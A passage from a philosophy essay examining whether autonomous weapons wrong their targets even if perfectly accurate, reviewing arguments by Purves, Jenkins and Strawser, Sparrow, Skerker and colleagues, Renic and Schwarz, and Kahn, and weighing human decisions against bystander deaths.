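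MacIntosh (2016) would presumably welcome a perfectly accurate oracle. *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce law, including the law of war, and claims that the values behind the rule of law require automation. An oracle has no favourites and treats like cases alike, which is part of what people want from the rule of law. But they also want to understand why the state punishes someone, and a machine that only prints numbers would not allow that.

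### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer one explanation of why the complaint that nobody considered the person's case might have force in combat. They argue that even a machine whose moral decisions were as good as ours should not decide matters of life and death, because it could not act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason seems to require something like beliefs and desires, which they think machines lack.

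"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" compares the machine with a racist soldier whose country goes to war for a just cause against people he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, yet most of us would prefer that someone else fought in his place. A sociopath who follows the rules and feels nothing is also disturbing, and the machine is more like him than like the racist.

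The main difficulty with the argument is that a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either. Skerker and colleagues, who include two of the argument's inventors, concede this and write that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome the machines. Young (2022) adds in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* that the argument is vulnerable to the case that autonomous weapons could preserve human life. James Simpson (2024) considers the argument unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*.

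It also has an odd consequence for mines. An ordinary mine does not select its victims, but a mine fitted with a camera and software that let children walk past safely does, and without acting for reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that this creates a serious objection that the ordinary mine did not face, although they allow that sparing civilians counts in the modified mine's favour.

A deeper problem is that motives are mainly evidence about the killer. Suppose the racist soldier shoots one man in a trench and a decent soldier shoots the man next to him. The racist's victim may have been insulted as well as killed, because his killer despised him. A machine doesn't despise anyone, so its victim does not suffer that insult. The machine's lack of reasons may justify unease about the army that uses it, but does not clearly wrong the person killed.

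### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow focuses more directly on the target. He starts from Nagel's principle that an attack must be aimed at a person as a subject, and infers that even enemies in war must stand in an interpersonal relationship. A soldier who asks whether a man is a combatant acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow writes that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, there is in some sense nobody who decides whether the target should live.

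Sparrow recognises that his objection depends on how we describe the robot. If it is the killer, the relationship is missing, but if it is a tool, the relationship is between the target and the officer who sent it. That officer does not know whom the robot will kill, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know either. When soldiers lay a mine, its victim is not even settled. Sparrow accepts that if those killings can be respectful, ignorance of the victim's identity does not make a robot's killing disrespectful.

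Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow may also have missed the point of Nagel's argument. On their reading, an attacker respects someone by targeting them for something they chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, rather than for their ethnicity or location. A sophisticated machine could make that distinction.

Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Societies differ much more over what counts as mutilation than over the duty to treat the dead with respect. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to killer robots, and concludes that exposing people to death by robot treats them "like vermin".

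The corpse is a good example because it shows that someone can wrong a person who will never know about it, and the procedural objection depends on wrongs of that kind. The survey is weaker evidence, since people may be hostile to killer robots largely because they expect them to kill the wrong people. To find out, researchers would have to ask about a robot that respondents believed would never make that mistake.

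Sparrow denies that a weapon's errors are what make it evil in itself. His rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), points out that if a weapon were evil only because nobody could use it discriminately or proportionately, calling it evil in itself would add nothing to the ordinary rules. So he can consistently condemn a perfectly accurate robot. But he demands a respectful means of killing, which is not the same as a fair process, since we owe a corpse respect but not a hearing.

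Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, sets a basic standard that avoids the problem of convention. An attack in a just war respects human dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimizes incidental harm to them. A machine meets the standard if it does what a responsible combatant would do. The standard has the advantage of being testable, but a critic will object that it defines respect by conduct alone, because the critic denies that conduct is enough.

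### What soldiers may expect of one another

Skerker and colleagues try to explain why even perfect conduct would not be enough. Their argument relies on the moral equality of combatants, the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to fight and the same exposure to attack:

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. This is why police can arrest a tourist without wronging her, as long as they follow the rules.
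2. For the same reason, soldiers give up to enemy soldiers their claim not to be attacked within the rules of war. They need not say so. It comes with the role, and both sides benefit.
3. Only someone who can bear duties can receive such a permission. That requires an understanding of why a life matters, which people get partly from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die.
4. A machine has no such understanding, however well it imitates someone who does. Soldiers therefore cannot give up their claim to it.
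5. An officer cannot pass on her own permission to the machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.
6. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers therefore violates their rights.

If this is right, even perfect accuracy would not solve the problem, because nobody has given the machine permission to kill. Every person it attacks would be an illegitimate target, including an armed enemy in uniform. This explanation comes closest to the conclusion of the procedural objection, because on this view the target himself is wronged.

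Skerker and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the idea that soldiers hand their rights over to someone. On McMahan's account of liability, people can lose the right not to be killed without giving it to anyone. Skerker and colleagues aim to explain why so many people find autonomous weapons repugnant, not to convince people who reject the equality of combatants.

Even if we accept the equality of combatants, the fifth step is doubtful. A client can sign a form that lets her accountant use another firm, and soldiers could likewise accept rules that let an enemy officer use a machine. If human troops sometimes shoot men who are surrendering and a perfect machine never does, a soldier who thought about it before the war might well prefer to face the machine. By accepting such rules, he would give the officer permission to use the machine without giving the machine any rights.

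Skerker and colleagues could answer that the officer does not count as targeting anyone when the machine chooses the target. But people can be responsible for what they do through an agent that lacks full moral understanding. Simpson and Müller give the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight. Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out. If a commander remains responsible when he acts through a child, it is not obvious why an officer's connection to her target should disappear when she acts through a machine.

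The argument also requires less of human soldiers than many critics want. Skerker and colleagues require only that a soldier have the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has that capacity, so under their argument his victim can't complain that the decision lacked a human. The argument supports requiring a person to choose the target, but not requiring that person to think about the choice.

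### The wrong of systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, locate the wrong in the targeting process rather than its material effect. They worry about "intensified systematization", in which calculating, classifying and optimising for elimination take over. They argue that this degrades both the people targeted and the people who kill them. Fixed categories hide differences that might show someone should not die. Those who kill stop exercising judgement because a trusted authority has approved the task, routine gives them few chances to question it, and the victims no longer seem fully human.

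Renic and Schwarz illustrate this with examples from history. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting bodies, and soldiers treated anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a possible enemy. Barack Obama said the machinery of the drone programme had become too easy, and he had to remind people that "this isn't target practice". Renic and Schwarz do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide, and they accept that some systematic organisation of war is harmless or even good. The laws of war, for example, are themselves fixed rules.

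These examples are persuasive about the dangers of real weapons, but less so about perfect ones. Body counts were terrible largely because they led soldiers to kill civilians, and a legally perfect machine would not attack civilians. Renic and Schwarz also object that autonomous weapons cannot recognise everything that bears on whether a person is liable, but a morally perfect weapon would, by definition. They would probably reply that such perfection is a fantasy, since war never offers that much certainty. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect weapon, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with using one if it existed.

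Their historical cases also involved people at every stage, so a human decision about each target did not prevent the abuses. The concern that killing becomes too easy does survive, even if a machine follows the law perfectly, because the law lets an army kill enemy soldiers whose deaths achieve very little. If killing them takes no effort and troubles nobody, an army might kill 5,000 when 500 would have been enough to win, and all 5,000 deaths could be lawful. A morally perfect machine would carry out only the necessary killings, because on McMahan's account liability cannot justify an unnecessary one.

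Even morally perfect weapons could damage the people who use them. A society might become callous even if it killed only people it was permitted to kill. But this gives the soldiers and the society they return to grounds for complaint, not the target.

### Public authority to kill

Whether a killing is permissible sometimes depends on who does it. If a prisoner is due to hang in the morning and his victim's brother strangles him the night before, the brother commits murder, even if the sentence was just. Similarly, an enemy soldier in war is a lawful target for opposing troops, but a civilian who shoots him may face trial. Skerker and colleagues hold that such a civilian wrongs the soldier, provided the soldier has been following the rules.

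A critic could therefore argue that only someone who holds a public office may use the state's power to kill, and that a machine holds none. This argument does not depend on accuracy, since the brother strangled the right man but held no office.

Officials can exercise authority through rules and instruments. A judge who signs a warrant doesn't have to make the arrest, and an officer with proper authority can order an attack that a machine carries out. Public authority requires that someone entitled to give the order gave it and can answer for it, but it does not obviously require that person to pick each target. If a weapon killed people outside the terms of its order, nobody would have authorised those deaths, but a legally perfect weapon would presumably stay within those terms.

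The enemy soldier may also not be the right person to complain about a lack of authority, since he does not recognise the attacking state's authority. That state's citizens have a better complaint, because it kills in their name and they need to be able to hold someone to account.

### Missiles and artillery

Defenders of autonomous weapons usually reply to all these arguments that missiles and artillery fail the same tests. An officer who fires a missile at a barracks has reasons for attacking the building, but none that concern any one of the 60 soldiers inside. She has no more of a relationship with them than a drone's commander has with its victims. An artillery plan that assigns shells to map squares by the minute also makes killing highly systematic. If the officer's authority covers firing the missile, it should also cover using the drone.

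The clearest answer comes from Skerker and colleagues, who object to machines sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war at least as well as soldiers do. When someone fires a rifle or a missile, they say, that person does the targeting, whereas an autonomous weapon targets people itself. They grant that an unsophisticated machine is only a means by which its user kills.

A defender may object that any machine able to follow the rules better than soldiers must understand morality, so soldiers could give up their rights to it after all. Skerker and colleagues reply by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. Taking a camera for a gun is an empirical mistake, reacting too slowly or missing is a practical mistake, and knowing all the facts but weighing them wrongly is a moral mistake. A machine could follow the rules better than soldiers by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, without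 understanding anything about morality.

That reply succeeds against the objection, but the distinction between weapons that target and weapons that don't remains shaky. Suppose one officer fires the missile and kills all 60 soldiers at once, while another sends a drone that finds and kills the same 60 one by one. Both officers targeted each soldier if aiming at his group is enough, and neither did if an officer has to pick him out herself. Only the drone picked out individual soldiers, but it is hard to see why that should give them a complaint they would not have had against the missile.

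The two officers know different things. The missile's officer knows which building she is attacking and when. Sparrow defines autonomous weapons partly by the uncertainty that remains about whom they will attack, and why, even when they work perfectly. That uncertainty is a strong reason for caution with ordinary machines. But an officer who uses a legally perfect machine knows that whoever it attacks will be a lawful target, and the missile's officer cannot know this about everyone she attacks if a cleaner is in the barracks.

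Sparrow notes that the comparison can instead make people more uncomfortable about missiles and mines. Someone who condemns all killing of unseen people can consistently condemn perfect drones too, but this gives them no special objection to autonomy.

### Thirty wrongful deaths

Suppose an army fighting a just war has to carry out 1,000 strikes, each aimed at one enemy fighter. The strikes wrongfully kill 30 bystanders if people choose the targets and none if a machine does. About 1,000 fighters die either way. The army therefore causes one wrongful bystander death for about every 33 fighters whose targeting it leaves to people.

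A bystander who objects to a human decision has a plainly stronger complaint than a fighter who demands one, because her life is at stake and the decision will not save his. We can see this by comparing the two directly, without adding up lives. Simpson and Müller's test of fair risk likewise does not depend on the total number of deaths.

Adding up the complaints actually helps the critic. Let *L* be the badness of one wrongful death and *w* the badness of dying without a human decision when one would have died anyway. The human decision is then worth its price only if

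1,000 × *w* > 30 × *L*,

or in other words if *w* is more than 3% of *L*. Someone who takes the dignity of the enemy very seriously might accept that figure. But it would commit them to letting one innocent person die so that 33 others could be killed more respectfully, which few people would defend to her family.

A critic may answer that rights cannot be weighed against the number of lives saved. We may not frame one innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five, so if killing by machine violates the fighter's rights, perhaps the army may not do it even to save bystanders. But other people would do the killing in the riot, whereas here the army itself kills the 30 bystanders if it rejects the machine, and it would be responsible for their deaths. The critic could still say that the army should call off the strikes. In a just war, that would leave the people the strikes were meant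 to protect without a defense, and they could reasonably ask why the enemy's claim to a human decision should count for more than their lives.

Kahn considers a commander who needs to capture an important position during a just war. Her only available soldiers are likely to attack civilians, but she also has machines that reliably tell civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks dignity permits her to use the machines, and requires her to if capturing the position would prevent grave assaults on the dignity of civilians. He then supposes that she also has disciplined troops who would probably obey the rules. If the machines would tell civilians from combatants even better than these troops, he thinks she must still use the machines, unless something else counts against it. This judgement is the most demanding, because these troops have done nothing wrong.

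Civilians might say they would rather face the machines, but Sparrow warns against treating this as consent, because an army that offers people a choice between its robots and its badly trained teenagers is threatening them with both. He is right that the preference does not give the army permission to endanger them. But it still matters when a critic insists on human soldiers, because the critic would be imposing the greater danger on civilians against their wishes.

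Some supporters of these objections do not claim that the objections outweigh the bystanders' lives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that the reason against using autonomous weapons always applies but could be outweighed if the machines were much better than soldiers. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether their objection overrides the benefits. On these views, the demand for a human decision can still apply when machines are perfectly accurate, but protecting bystanders can outweigh it. The demand would matter most where meeting it would endanger few additional bystanders, for instance if people and machines caused equal numbers of wrongful deaths.

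This loss of life is also often avoidable, for the reason Asaro gave when he proposed using the machine as an adviser. If there is time, an officer can choose each target and the perfect machine can block the 30 wrongful attacks. The only drawbacks of the human decision are then some delay and any proper targets the officer spares by mistake. If he spares 50, and one in ten of those goes on to kill someone, five people die instead of 30. That is a more reasonable loss, though those five could still object. The full loss occurs when there is no time for a human to decide well, or when the enemy has cut the radio link.

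Philosophers also disagree about who has to prove their case. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to develop these weapons, and that any argument against them must outweigh those reasons. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that supporters of a ban have not yet made their case, and that their arguments from principle rest on dubious premises.

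If the machine is perfect, this seems fair. But the army has to show that it is perfect before using it, and a clean record is only limited evidence of that. A machine that wrongfully killed someone in three of every 1,000 strikes would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 strikes without a wrongful death. Such a record would be good evidence that the machine is safer than soldiers who cause 30 wrongful deaths per 1,000 strikes, but not that it is safer than soldiers who cause two.
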